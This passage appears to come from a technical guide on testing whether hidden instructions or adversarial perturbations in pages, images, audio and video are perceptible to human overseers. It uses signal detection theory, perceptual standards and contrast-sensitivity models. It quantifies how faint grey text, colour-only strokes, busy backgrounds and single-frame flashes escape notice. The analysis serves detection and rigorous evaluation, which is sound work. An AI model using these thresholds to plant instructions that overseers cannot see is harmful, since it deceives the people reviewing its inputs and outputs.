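The reviewer has to decide how odd a page must seem before they report it, and that cut-off is the criterion. Altered pages that score above it are hits, and clean pages that score above it are false alarms. A reviewer who lowers the criterion gets more of both.

The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

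d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The formula can be derived by placing the centre of the clean curve at 0 and the criterion at k. The false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve above k, so z(false-alarm rate) is −k. The altered curve is centred on d′, so z(hit rate) is d′ − k. Subtracting z(false-alarm rate) from z(hit rate) cancels k, which represents the reviewer's reluctance to report, and leaves d′.

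Reluctance has its own measure, c, which is the distance from the criterion to the point midway between the curves:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A positive c means the reviewer leans towards "clean". Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.

In a two-way forced choice, the reviewer sees an altered page and a clean one and picks the odder of the two, so no criterion is involved. The difference between the two scores averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the noise in both pages contributes. The reviewer is right whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

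share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position back into a share. The usual threshold of 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

This differs from the simple account given earlier, in which a listener either hears the radio or guesses. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, errors in signal detection theory occur when noise makes the wrong option seem stronger, not when someone guesses at random. On this view, a viewer at the 75% threshold has weak evidence on every trial, and that evidence sometimes favors the wrong option.

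### Two reviewers with the same detection rate

Two reviewers each check 50 manipulated images and 50 clean ones. Each flags 21 of the manipulated images (42%). The first also flags one clean image (2%), while the second flags 20 clean images (40%).

For the first reviewer, d′ is −0.20 − (−2.05), or about 1.85. For the second, it is −0.20 − (−0.25), or about 0.05. In a two-way forced choice, the first would pick the manipulated image about 90% of the time and the second about 51%. The first reviewer sees the manipulation well but is cautious about reporting it (c is about 1.1), while the second can barely tell the images apart.

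The 42% detection rate applies to both reviewers, so a detection rate alone can't show whether something was visible. For example, viewers in Zhao and colleagues' test identified four in ten altered images, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the same viewers called clean images altered. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it a "surprisingly common mistake" to test people only on items that contain the signal.

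Counting all correct answers does not solve the problem. The first reviewer labels 70% of the 100 images correctly, but with the same eyesight would get 90% in a forced choice. The encyclopedia compares two people in a memory test who both have a d′ of about 2 but score 84% and 74%, because the second says "yes" more readily.

Results are hardest to interpret when a reviewer flags no images. The hit and false-alarm rates are then both zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers take d′ to be 0 in this case. They also describe a correction that adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of images of each kind, which gives 0 here too if there were equal numbers of each kind. But neither zero measures what the reviewer could see. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1, enough to pick the altered image from a pair 76% of the time, but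 flags an image only when it scores at least 3.5 standard deviations above the average clean one. This reviewer would flag none of 50 altered images about 70% of the time.

People have ordinary reasons to set the criterion high. Stanislaw and Todorov describe an old finding that people needed a stronger stimulus to report swear words than neutral ones. They may have wanted more evidence before reporting a swear word because they didn't expect one in a laboratory and would be embarrassed to be wrong. Another explanation was that the mind shields itself from unpleasant words. An employee who suspects a hidden instruction in a client's document may also want more evidence before reporting it, for the same reasons.

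Instructions can also move the criterion. Viewers who are told "only mark an image if you are sure" will report few detections, whatever they can see. Radiologists in the 1940s disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they had different criteria, so their profession had them go through all the images with a low criterion first, then look again at the positives with a high one.

### When the curves have different widths

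The formula for d′ removes the criterion only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width especially doubtful. It could fail for manipulated images because the same perturbation may stand out against a clear sky and vanish in gravel, which would make altered images vary more than clean ones.

Suppose the altered curve is centred one unit above the clean one and is one and a half times as wide. A reviewer whose criterion is 0.5 units above the clean centre flags 63% of the altered images and 31% of the clean ones, for a d′ of 0.83. If the same reviewer raises the criterion to 2, they flag 25% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones, and d′ rises to 1.33 even though their eyesight hasn't changed.

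Confidence ratings can reveal this problem, while yes-or-no answers can't. Each step on the rating scale acts as a separate criterion, so the experimenter can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step. The area under the resulting curve runs from 0.5 for no ability to 1 for perfect ability. It equals the share correct in a two-way forced choice, and it doesn't require the distributions for altered and clean items to be equally wide. Asking "how sure are you, from 1 to 6?" takes little more effort than asking "altered or clean?", so anyone who makes claims about visibility has good reason to ask for ratings.

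### Pooling several judgements

A manipulation that one reviewer can hardly see may be obvious to a group. Suppose several reviewers rate how odd each page looks, and someone averages the ratings. The gap between altered and clean pages stays the same on average, but the reviewers' noise partly cancels. If their judgements are independent, the standard deviation of the average shrinks by the square root of their number, n, so

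d′ of the group = d′ of one reviewer × √n

One reviewer with a d′ of 0.3 picks the altered page from a pair 58% of the time. A group of 25 such reviewers has a d′ of 1.5 and picks correctly 86% of the time.

The method of combining judgements also matters. If the 25 reviewers each give only a yes or a no, with a criterion midway between the curves, counting the votes yields a d′ of about 1.2. If an organisation instead rejects any page that even one reviewer flags, the result is worse. Reviewers with a d′ of 0.3 who flag 2% of clean pages flag about 4% of altered ones. With 25 such reviewers, the organisation will reject 64% of altered pages and 40% of clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The earlier calculation for ten viewers counted only the detections, but false alarms add up in the same way.

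Independence often fails. A clean page with a scanning smudge looks odd to everyone, and a low-resolution preview hides the same detail from everyone. Reviewers who took the same training course will look for the same signs, and those who can see one another's votes may follow them. If ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' noise, then

d′ of the group = d′ of one reviewer × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

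If the noise in the 25 reviewers' judgments has a correlation of 0.2, their combined d′ is 0.62 instead of 1.5, and adding more reviewers would not raise it above 0.67. The noise is even more correlated when one person looks 25 times. Second looks still help, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that signal detection theory successfully predicts how repeated inspections improve performance in industry.

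Assuming that reviewers' detections are independent is safer when claiming that something is hidden, because this treats the reviewers as more able to detect it. A claim that a team will catch manipulations should be based on the correlation measured in that team.

### Standards for invisible and inaudible loss

Engineers who compress pictures and sound have long needed to show that people can't tell the compressed version from the original. Their standards have to specify how to test people and what counts as passing.

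The main standard for pictures is ISO/IEC 29170-2, *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation* (2015). It sets the just-noticeable difference at the usual 75% correct and calls compression "visually lossless" if the results meet a quality level fixed in advance. According to Sudhama, Cutone and colleagues' *Visually Lossless Compression of High Dynamic Range Images* (2018), the recommended level is that no observer identifies the correct image on more than 75% of trials.

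The test makes differences far easier to see than they would be in ordinary use, so the standard is stricter than a d′ of 0.95 per person makes it look. In the version that Sudhama and colleagues ran, viewers saw two panels side by side. One alternated the original picture with the compressed version five times a second, while the other alternated the original with itself. Everything the two versions shared stayed still, so any visible difference appeared as flicker. Viewers had four seconds to say which panel flickered, and a tone told them when they were wrong. An overseer with one copy of a document has no such help. Someone who borrows the 75% threshold but shows people single images keeps the lenient threshold without the flicker comparison that made the standard strict.

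Judging by the best observer also makes the result depend on the size of the panel. The standard calls for 30 showings of each image, and an image fails if any observer gets 23 or more right. If every observer's true rate is 65%, each has about a 12% chance of reaching 23 by luck, so the image fails about half the time with five observers and 93% of the time with 20. A company that wants to pass could test fewer people. Sudhama and colleagues call the rule "extremely sensitive to outliers". The display-industry group VESA instead uses the average and the standard deviation. It counts an image as lossy if the average is above 75%, and as borderline if the average is lower but adding one standard deviation reaches 75%. This is steadier, but an image can pass even when one observer in ten reliably sees a difference.

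*Overview of the JPEG XS core coding system subjective evaluations*, by Willème, Mahmoudpour and colleagues, describes tests that let viewers answer "no decision" to spare them stress and fatigue. This seemingly minor change makes the results depend again on each viewer's criterion for reporting a difference. The scoring gave full credit for a correct answer and half credit for no decision, and it treated an image as perfectly transparent if every viewer chose no decision. A viewer who would be right 65% of the time if forced to choose, but who dislikes guessing, therefore gets the same score as one who sees nothing. The testers did remove viewers who missed obvious flaws in control images, but that check can't detect caution about faint flaws. In a test of hidden instructions, a "no decision" option would favour whoever claims that the instruction is invisible.

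The equivalent for sound is the International Telecommunication Union's BS.1116, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015). Each listener compares three recordings. The first is the known original, and the other two are the original again and the processed version, in random order. The listener can switch between all three and grades the last two from 1.0 ("very annoying") to 5.0 ("imperceptible"). A listener who can't hear the processing will sometimes mark down the original, so over many trials the differences between the two grades average about zero.

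The ITU method uses a statistical test of whether each listener did better than guessing, rather than a pass mark like 75%. According to the ITU, there is "no 'correct' significance level", although 0.05 is traditional. The method is stricter about listeners, who should be experts trained on the flaws they will be asked to find. Testers can discard data from listeners who turn out to have been guessing. Kiefer and colleagues did the reverse when they excluded the volunteers who saw too well. The ITU's approach suits a claim of invisibility better, because a guesser's results would only make the processing look harder to hear.

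The most useful rule in the ITU text is that if no listener can tell the recordings apart, the testers must show that the experiment could have revealed a difference. They do this with "anchors", recordings with flaws that experts are known to hear but novices are not. If the listeners catch the anchors but not the processing, the result counts as evidence of true transparency. If any listener misses the anchors, the testers have to replace that listener and run the experiment again. A test of hidden instructions could include pages with slightly darker text for the same purpose. Without such a check, viewers might miss an instruction only because the screen was dim or they were bored.

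### Choosing the bound

These standards set different cut-offs, and engineers have not settled on one elsewhere. Allison, Brunnström and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on the definition of visually lossless quality*, found no widely accepted definition of "visually lossless" and suggested several levels, each tied to the test used to assess it. The image-software company Cloudinary similarly objects that the flicker test only classifies images as lossless or not, although some uses can tolerate a little visible loss and others need even higher fidelity.

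The scale has a much better claim to be principled because it separates reviewers' ability to see an instruction from their reluctance to report it. It also links yes-or-no answers to forced choices, so laboratories using different methods can compare results, and it predicts how well a group of reviewers can perform. It works for recognising instructions as well as detecting them, provided that the "clean" pages contain legitimate instructions and reviewers have to tell these from hidden ones. Its weak point is the assumption about the shape of the curves, which researchers can check using ratings.

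The cut-off is still a choice, but the table shows what several possible bounds would mean in practice if the curves are equally wide and the judgements are independent.

| Correct in a two-way choice | d′ | Altered pages flagged by a reviewer who flags 2% of clean ones | Correct in a two-way choice after averaging 25 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 2.2% | 55% |
| 55% | 0.18 | 3.0% | 74% |
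| 60% | 0.36 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 14% | over 99.9% |

The 75% convention is too loose for calling an instruction hidden. At that level, a cautious reviewer working alone would flag one altered page in seven, and a group that pooled its ratings would hardly ever choose wrongly. A visible flaw in a compressed film slightly reduces the viewer's enjoyment, but a single detection can end an attack. The 55% threshold in the earlier example of a testable claim is more defensible. At 55%, a lone reviewer flags altered pages barely more often than clean ones, and even 25 reviewers who pool their judgements score just below 75%.

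One way to choose the bound is to decide how many people the claim covers and work backwards. To keep a pooled group of n independent viewers below a d′ of 0.95, each viewer's d′ must be below 0.95 / √n. For 25 people that is 0.19, or about 55% correct. For 10,000 it is less than 0.01, or 50.3% correct, and a researcher would need well over 100,000 trials to tell that from guessing. The recipients of a mass email don't average their impressions, and their judgements aren't independent, so this bound is stricter than it needs to be for them. But the calculation shows that a claim of invisibility to "humans" in general, without a stated number of viewers, is close to untestable for anything that changes the pixels on the screen.

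## Calculate whether a change can be seen or heard

Subtracting two renderings shows how many grey levels separate them, but viewers see the light a screen emits, so a difference of one grey level can be obvious on one screen and invisible on another. Vision scientists have measured how much contrast people need to see simple patterns, so before recruiting anyone, an investigator can often estimate whether a typical viewer could see a change. Ahumada and Watson, in *A spatial standard observer based on contrast energy*, list three ways to make this estimate: work from studies of similar patterns, run a computer model of vision on the images, or add up the energy in the pattern's contrast.

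### The contrast sensitivity function

The calculation starts from two properties of a pattern, its contrast and its fineness. For a pattern of light and dark stripes, the usual measure is Michelson contrast:

C = (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin)

L is luminance, the light each part of the screen gives off, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). White on a laptop screen is often around 300 cd/m².

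Vision scientists express fineness of detail in cycles per degree (cpd). A cycle is one dark stroke plus one light gap. A degree is an angle at the eye, which covers about one centimetre of a screen 60 centimetres away. They use an angle because the same letter makes a smaller image in the eye when it is further away.

The contrast sensitivity function gives the inverse of the lowest visible contrast at each fineness of pattern, so a threshold of 0.5% is a sensitivity of 200. In a test of whether computer-vision models share basic traits of human sight, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) put the human peak at 2 to 4 cpd. Sensitivity is lower for finer patterns mainly because the eye's optics blur them, and for coarser ones because neighbouring nerve cells inhibit each other. This inhibition helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting. *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle*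 describes the area under this curve as a window containing the patterns people can see.

A current model of the function is castleCSF. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, fitted one set of formulas to measurements from 18 studies. The model splits the difference between a pattern and its background into three parts: black–white, red–green and yellow–violet. It multiplies the contrast of each part by people's sensitivity to it, then squares and adds the results:

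E = (S₁C₁)² + (S₂C₂)² + (S₃C₃)²

The pattern is at threshold when E equals 1. Each sensitivity S depends on the pattern's fineness, size and flicker rate, the background brightness, and how far the pattern is from where the viewer is looking.

### Grey 127 on grey 128

Suppose someone writes in grey level 127 on a background of 128, the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store. On a screen with a gamma of 2.2, the light from a pixel is proportional to its value raised to the power 2.2. The contrast is then

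C = (128^2.2 − 127^2.2) / (128^2.2 + 127^2.2) ≈ 0.86%

The strokes and the gaps between them are each 2 pixels wide, so one cycle is 4 pixels long. At 64 pixels per degree, close to the 60 that Cai and colleagues consider typical of modern monitors, the pattern has 16 cycles per degree (cpd). If the overseer zooms in fourfold, each cycle covers 16 pixels and the frequency drops to 4 cpd.

Ashraf and colleagues' published parameters give the following thresholds for a grey background of 100 cd/m². The sizes are at 100% zoom.

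| Amount of faint text | Threshold at 100% zoom (16 cpd) | Threshold at 400% zoom (4 cpd) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cycles, about one letter | 23% | 3.1% |
| Patch with a radius of 16 pixels, about a short word | 3.7% | 0.49% |
| Patch with a radius of 64 pixels, several lines of a few words | 2.4% | 0.33% |

At 100% zoom, the text's 0.86% contrast is below all three thresholds. At 400%, the contrast is the same, but the word and the block of text are now above their thresholds. The single letter is still below its threshold, and more zoom would not help, because the model's threshold for two cycles never falls below about 2%.

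Zooming in makes the strokes coarser and the patch bigger, and the word becomes visible only because both change. If the strokes became coarser but the patch stayed the same size, the threshold for the word would fall only to about 1.6%, still well above 0.86%. Leaning in has a similar effect until the eye can no longer focus.

Real text differs from these stripes in two ways. Its strokes have sharp edges, which makes them slightly easier to see than the smooth gratings used in experiments. Their main component has 4/π times the contrast, or about 1.1% here, which doesn't change any of the conclusions. More importantly, dark strokes on a lighter page make the whole line of text slightly darker on average, and this coarse band may be visible when the strokes are not. An overseer could then see a faint smudge at 100% zoom without seeing any letters, so the calculation for the strokes doesn't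 show that the text as a whole is hidden.

### Brightness, colour and the corner of the eye

Dimming the screen can put the zoomed-in word back below threshold. If the grey gives off only 2 cd/m², as it might on a laptop at its lowest setting, the model's threshold for the word rises from 0.49% to about 1.6%. Very bright screens don't make the word much easier to see. In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions for HDR Displays*, Kim, Ashraf and colleagues tested 21 people on backgrounds from 0.02 to 7,000 cd/m² and found that sensitivity to black–white patterns was highest between 20 and 200 cd/m². In that range, people reliably saw small patches with 2 to 3% contrast, which fits the model's figure for two cycles. Light reflected from the room also lowers contrast, halving it if the reflections add as much light as the screen gives off.

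People see much less fine detail in colour than in brightness. Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate that red–green vision on its own stops at about 12 cpd, so strokes at 16 cpd that differ from the page only in hue should be invisible until the overseer zooms in. But two colours that are equally bright to the average person usually differ slightly in brightness to any particular person. Kim and colleagues found that people saw fine coloured patterns better than their model predicted, they think because some brightness contrast remained. A calculation for the average viewer can therefore miss a difference that an individual sees.

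Sensitivity also falls with eccentricity, the angle between a pattern and where the viewer is looking. At ten degrees, or about ten centimetres on a screen at normal distance, the model's threshold is about ten times higher at 4 cpd in most directions, and nearly three times higher at 1 cpd. *Foveated Rendering* (2022), a survey of computer graphics that draw less detail away from the viewer's gaze, reports that sensitivity to red–green patterns falls even faster than sensitivity to brightness.

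Even these figures overstate what people notice during ordinary work. *Towards Attention-aware Foveated Rendering* (2023) points out that the volunteers in such experiments were concentrating on the spot where the pattern would appear. An overseer reading a paragraph isn't concentrating on the margin in that way. But an overseer who suspects something will look straight at the margin, so a claim that text is hidden should use the threshold at the centre of gaze.

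### Busy backgrounds

All the thresholds so far are for plain backgrounds. A busy background can hide a pattern that would be obvious on a blank page, an effect called masking. It is strongest when the background contains detail of similar fineness and orientation. Engineers often approximate it with a rule of this form:

C = C₀ × (Cm / C₀)^0.7

C₀ is the threshold on a plain background, Cm is the contrast of the background's own detail, and the rule applies when Cm is greater than C₀. If C₀ is 0.5% and the background is gravel with a contrast of 20% at the same fineness, the threshold rises to about 6.6%. Lettering at 3% contrast would be hidden in the gravel but visible in the clear sky above it. The rule divides the background's contrast by C₀ because Ashraf and colleagues note that masking looks much the same across brightness, fineness and colour when contrast is measured relative to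 people's sensitivity.

The exponent varies between experiments, and a barely visible background can make a pattern slightly easier to see. A photograph also has detail at many levels of fineness, so a calculation has to treat each level separately in each area of the image, which few people would do by hand.

### Accessibility ratios answer a different question

Web designers already have a contrast rule, and it is tempting to use it here. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines ask for a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between text and background, or 3 to 1 for large text. The ratio is

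(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ and L₂ are the lighter and darker luminances on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.05 allows for stray light. The guidelines set these minimums so that people, including many with moderately poor eyesight, can read comfortably. Text far below the minimum can still be easy to see. Letters at grey level 238 on white have a ratio of about 1.16 to 1, a clear failure, but their Michelson contrast is 7.6%, or about fifteen times the threshold for the zoomed-in word.

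Passing the contrast rule doesn't make text visible either, because the rule accounts for letter size only by setting a lower minimum ratio for large text. Black letters one pixel high on white have the highest possible ratio, 21 to 1, but nobody can read them. A tool that flags low ratios can help find suspicious text, but a passing ratio isn't evidence that an overseer could see the text.

### Testing the cap on pixel change

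Papers on adversarial perturbations mostly skip these calculations and use a cap on pixel change instead. The caps of 8 and 16 mentioned earlier limit the largest change to any colour value. This is one of a family of measures called p-norms:

‖x − x₀‖p = (Σ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

Here x₀ is the original image, x the altered one, and the sum runs over every colour value. With p = 1, the measure adds up all the changes. With p = 2, it is ordinary geometric distance, and as p goes to infinity, only the largest change counts. By convention, p = 0 counts how many values changed.

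In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any of these measures matches what people notice. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used p-norms. A fifth of those assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

Sixty-eight people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, took part in the experiment. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time. They submitted the image when it looked just noticeably different from the original, and could go back through the steps to check. If they saw no difference after 128 steps of an artificial change, they could give up.

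Sen and colleagues changed each photograph in ten ways. Eight changes were artificial and moved the chosen colour values towards the middle of the scale. They altered one, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values, in either the red channel or all three. The changed pixels formed a rectangle, scattered dots or a patch around the animal's eyes. The other two changes followed perturbations computed with standard attack methods. Four extra trials checked attention by suddenly making the picture very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 participants who responded within two steps of this change in all four trials.

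In the tests with artificial changes, no p-norm consistently predicted when participants would notice a change. All the altered values move by the same number of steps, a, so if there are s of them, the norm is a × s^(1/p). Whatever p is, two changes that affect the same number of values have the same norm at each step, so they should become noticeable at the same step. But when 288 red values changed in the cat photograph, the median participant noticed at step 37 if they were around the eyes and at step 62 if they were scattered. In the panda photograph, scattered changes to red alone took 57.5 steps to notice, while changes to the same number of values across all three channels took 31.

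A change to part of a picture can be easier to see than a change to the whole. In the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to a central rectangle at a median of 6 steps, compared with 9.5 when the whole picture changed. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the rectangle stood out against the black-and-white animal.

The usual caps limit the largest change without accounting for the size of the altered area. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed a large altered rectangle at 12 steps and a small one at 35. A cap of 16 allows both rectangles at 16 steps, though most participants would have noticed the large one and missed the small one.

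Sen and colleagues also rejected earth mover's distance, SSIM (a standard formula for image similarity), and distance inside a neural network. The 3-norm was the least bad measure they tried because its value varied least across the images people called just noticeably different, but it still varied a lot.

The design has limits, some of which the paper states. Participants could see the original, which a real overseer may not have. The study covered only images, using three photographs that people viewed on their own screens at unknown distances. Each participant also decided what counted as "just noticeable", so the step numbers reflect both eyesight and willingness to report, and others can't reuse them as thresholds. But the same people judged every kind of change, so willingness to report could explain the results only if they demanded more evidence for scattered dots than for changes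 around the eyes, which seems unlikely. The paper's rejection of p-norms as a measure of visibility looks sound.

A cap could still be a safe limit without matching perception if nobody could see any change within it, but it would have to be smaller than one grey level. The zoomed-in word above differs from its background by only one grey level and is already above threshold. Cai and colleagues had to feed their models decimal values because the steps in ordinary images are often larger than human thresholds. A cap of 16 allows stripes of 112 and 144 around mid-grey, a contrast of 27%, which anyone would see on a plain background. Viewers in the test by Zhao and colleagues still missed most altered images at that cap, probably because the photographs masked the changes.

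### What visual-difference models add

A visual-difference model automates the whole calculation. It takes the original and altered images, the screen's brightness and the viewing distance, and converts both images to the light the screen would emit. It then splits them into bands from coarse to fine detail, weights each band by the contrast sensitivity function and allows for masking. Many such models produce a map of where a viewer should notice a difference. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) uses castleCSF for its weights, so it can handle colour and video as well as still images.

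How accurately the models predict human thresholds depends on the test. ModelFest, a data set that vision researchers collected to compare models, contains four thresholds from each of 16 observers for each of 43 simple patterns on plain grey. On these patterns, HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results* give a typical error of 2.4 decibels for version 2.1 of that model, and the equivalent results for a well-known predictor from 1993 give 4.3 decibels. This means their contrast predictions are typically off by factors of about 1.3 and 1.6, respectively. For castleCSF, the error across all 18 studies is 3.59 decibels, a factor of 1.5, which Ashraf and colleagues compare to the normal variation between observers.

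These results are good, but they are mostly for isolated patterns on plain backgrounds, so we can't infer from them how accurate the models are for a computed perturbation spread across a street scene. Users also need to check what a model's output measures. ColorVideoVDP's overall score rates quality on a scale of "just objectionable differences", where a higher score means better quality. A viewer may notice a change without objecting to it, so a high score doesn't show that an instruction is hidden.

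### Sound

Hearing has a similar curve. In a quiet room, a healthy young adult can hear a 1,000-hertz tone at about 2 decibels and a 3,000-hertz tone at slightly less than zero, but a 100-hertz tone must reach about 27 decibels. An audio file alone doesn't show whether a sound is above this curve, because the level at the ear depends on the volume setting and the loudspeaker. Turning up the volume can make a quiet sound audible, just as zooming in can make a small detail visible.

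Masking matters even more for sound than for pictures, since few recordings have silent backgrounds. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, especially higher ones, and continues to hide them for up to about a fifth of a second after it stops. If a recording contains hiss at 60 decibels, spread evenly over 10,000 hertz, the hiss has a level of 20 decibels in each 1-hertz band. A 1,000-hertz tone has to be about 18 decibels above that level to be heard, so its threshold is about 38 decibels, compared with 2 decibels in silence. Filtering out the other frequencies can reveal a masked tone, but turning up the volume doesn't, because the hiss gets louder too.

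The example also shows that signal-to-noise ratio, which papers on audio often report, is as poor a measure of whether a change can be heard as the cap on pixels is of whether one can be seen. Listeners can just hear the tone when it is 22 decibels weaker than the hiss as a whole. If the same energy were spread across all frequencies as extra hiss, the ratio would be the same, but the total would rise by less than 0.03 decibels, which is too little for people to notice, since they need a rise of about one decibel.

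Music compression relies on such calculations, which work well for steady sounds. Speech is harder, because its level and frequencies change many times a second and listeners who know what to expect can pick out words that others miss. The listening tests of manipulated audio discussed in the next section are therefore better evidence than a calculation.

### Video

In video, flicker and brief frames also matter. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady. On an ordinary screen the threshold is around 50 or 60 flashes a second, but it varies. *Foveated Rendering* describes an old law that the threshold rises in proportion to the logarithm of the light's brightness, and similarly with its area. A flicker that is invisible on a dim phone may therefore be visible on a large, bright monitor.

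People detect flicker better at the edge of their vision than at the centre. According to *A Perceptual Model for Eccentricity-dependent Spatio-temporal Flicker Fusion* (2021), sensitivity to flicker peaks between 20 and 50 degrees from the point of gaze. An overseer may therefore notice a flicker beside the video window but stop seeing it when they look straight at it. *elaTCSF* (2025) notes that researchers have debated how this sensitivity changes with distance from the point of gaze for over 120 years without reaching a generally accepted explanation.

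Calculations are less reliable for flicker. Bozorgian, Ashraf and Mantiuk (2023), in *Spatiotemporal contrast sensitivity functions*, found that existing models inaccurately predicted the frequency above which people can't see flicker, and adapted two of them to predict it more accurately. Ashraf and colleagues left such measurements out of castleCSF because their formula for discs didn't seem to work for flickering ones.

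A rough calculation is often enough to tell whether viewers can see a single brief frame. For durations up to about a tenth of a second, visibility depends on contrast multiplied by duration. Letters shown in one frame of a 60-frames-per-second video last 17 milliseconds, so at 30% contrast they are about as visible as letters at 5% contrast shown for a tenth of a second. That is well above threshold on a plain background, so most viewers should see a flash, although few could read a sentence in it.

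The frames before and after the flash can mask it, as the rows of symbols masked words in the experiment by Kiefer and colleagues. A cut between scenes masks more than a still shot does. An overseer who can pause the video and step through it frame by frame can look at each frame for as long as they like, so the flash's short duration no longer hides anything.

### When a calculation is enough

People can often still see a change whose contrast is just below a calculated threshold. The ModelFest thresholds are the contrasts at which people are right 84% of the time, which in a two-way choice is far above the 55% suggested earlier as a bound. With a psychometric function of typical steepness, contrast has to fall to about half the 84% threshold before viewers are right only 55% of the time. The model can also be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the ModelFest observers differed from one another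 by about as much. Allowing two standard deviations for these two sources of error combined means lowering the contrast by a further factor of 3.3. On these assumptions, a change's contrast should be about six and a half times lower than the calculated threshold before anyone calls the change hidden without a test.

The grey text doesn't meet this standard even at 100% zoom, where the short word is only about four times below its threshold. If the strokes and gaps were one pixel wide, the fineness would be 32 cpd, and the threshold for a patch with a radius of one degree would be about 12%. A pattern at 0.86%, about fourteen times below that threshold, would pass as long as it left the average brightness unchanged and the overseer could not zoom in. If the overseer can zoom in, no text on plain mid-grey passes, because even one grey level is too large a difference.

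Calculation is better at showing that people can see a change than at showing that they can't. If a change on a plain background is more than about three times the threshold at a zoom and brightness that overseers actually use, nearly everyone with normal eyesight could see it if they looked at it, and a paper that calls it imperceptible is wrong. Calculation can also show that a sound is inaudible if it is far below the hearing threshold at the loudest setting the listener could use.

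Most disputed cases fall between these extremes, or involve busy photographs, speech or fast-changing video, where the models have had less testing. Contrast thresholds also measure only whether people can detect a change, not whether they would read a visible sentence or recognise it as an instruction. The investigator has to test people in these cases. The calculation is still worth doing first because it shows which zoom and brightness settings should make the change easiest to see, and a fair test has to include those settings.

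## Test people, and show that they cannot tell

When a calculation can't settle whether overseers could see a manipulation, the investigator has to show it to people. The meaning of the result depends heavily on the question they are asked. Someone who picks the altered image from a pair 75% of the time when forced to choose might identify only 35% of the altered images, or even 4%, when also allowed to answer "both look the same". Published studies have used several question formats, and some treat a low score as proof that people couldn't see the change.

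### Judging one image at a time

In a yes/no test, people look at one image at a time and say whether it has been altered. This resembles an overseer's job, since overseers rarely have a clean copy for comparison. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran a test of this kind with 330 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants.

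Each participant judged 50 pictures of birds. Ten photographs each appeared in five versions, one clean and four with perturbations capped at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps of colour value. Participants first saw a clean and a strongly altered example, then a clean and a barely altered one, so they knew the task could be hard. They flagged more than 80% of the images at a cap of 8 and more than half at a cap of 4, but did poorly at the lower caps.

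d′ depends on how often participants flagged clean photographs, which the paper shows in a chart but doesn't state as a number. With a hit rate of 80%, d′ would be about 2.1 if they flagged 10% of the clean photographs and 1.1 if they flagged 40%. Those values correspond to 93% and 78% correct in a two-way forced choice. The design may also have raised the hit rate. Four in five images were altered, so anyone who noticed had a reason to answer "altered" when unsure. Participants saw each bird five times and could compare the versions from memory.

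Zhao and colleagues do report clean-image figures for their test, in which viewers labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images. At a cap of 16, viewers flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. These rates match the cautious reviewer's in the earlier example, so they again imply a d′ of about 1.85 and 90% correct in a forced choice. At a cap of 8, viewers flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones, which implies a d′ of 0.88 and 73% correct.

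Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the altered images pass a human check at the higher cap. That fairly describes what these viewers let through, but they could probably see much more than they reported. The 90% estimate is rough because it depends on a false-alarm rate of 2%, which amounts to half an image per viewer. A rate of 4% would lower the estimate to 86%.

At the same cap of 8, viewers flagged 27% of the altered images in one study and over 80% in the other. The studies differed in their perturbations, the examples people saw beforehand, the share of altered images and probably the viewers' caution, so the cap alone does not determine how often people flag altered images.

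In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attack methods, and asked them to select the 20 that looked most altered. They told participants that exactly half the images were altered, although all 40 were. Participants selected 84%, 54%, 32% and 30% of the images from the four methods. Since everyone had to select half the images, these figures average 50% however visible the changes are. They rank the methods but aren't detection rates, because a method could score 30% even if everyone saw every change.

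### When "both look clean" is an allowed answer

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested changes confined to one patch of a picture. Their 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of an altered and a clean image, ten made with the new method and ten with an older one. For each pair, they could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked altered. They correctly identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for the new method and 94.5% for the older one.

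The 4.2% depends on how willing participants were to choose, because they could answer "both look clean" instead. The "no decision" option in the JPEG XS tests had the same effect. The table shows what signal detection theory predicts for a viewer who would be right 75% of the time if forced to choose.

| Rules and caution | Picks the altered image | Picks the clean image | Says they look the same |
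|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | 75% | 25% | not allowed |
| May decline, moderately cautious | 35% | 4% | 61% |
| May decline, very cautious | 4.2% | 0.1% | 95.7% |

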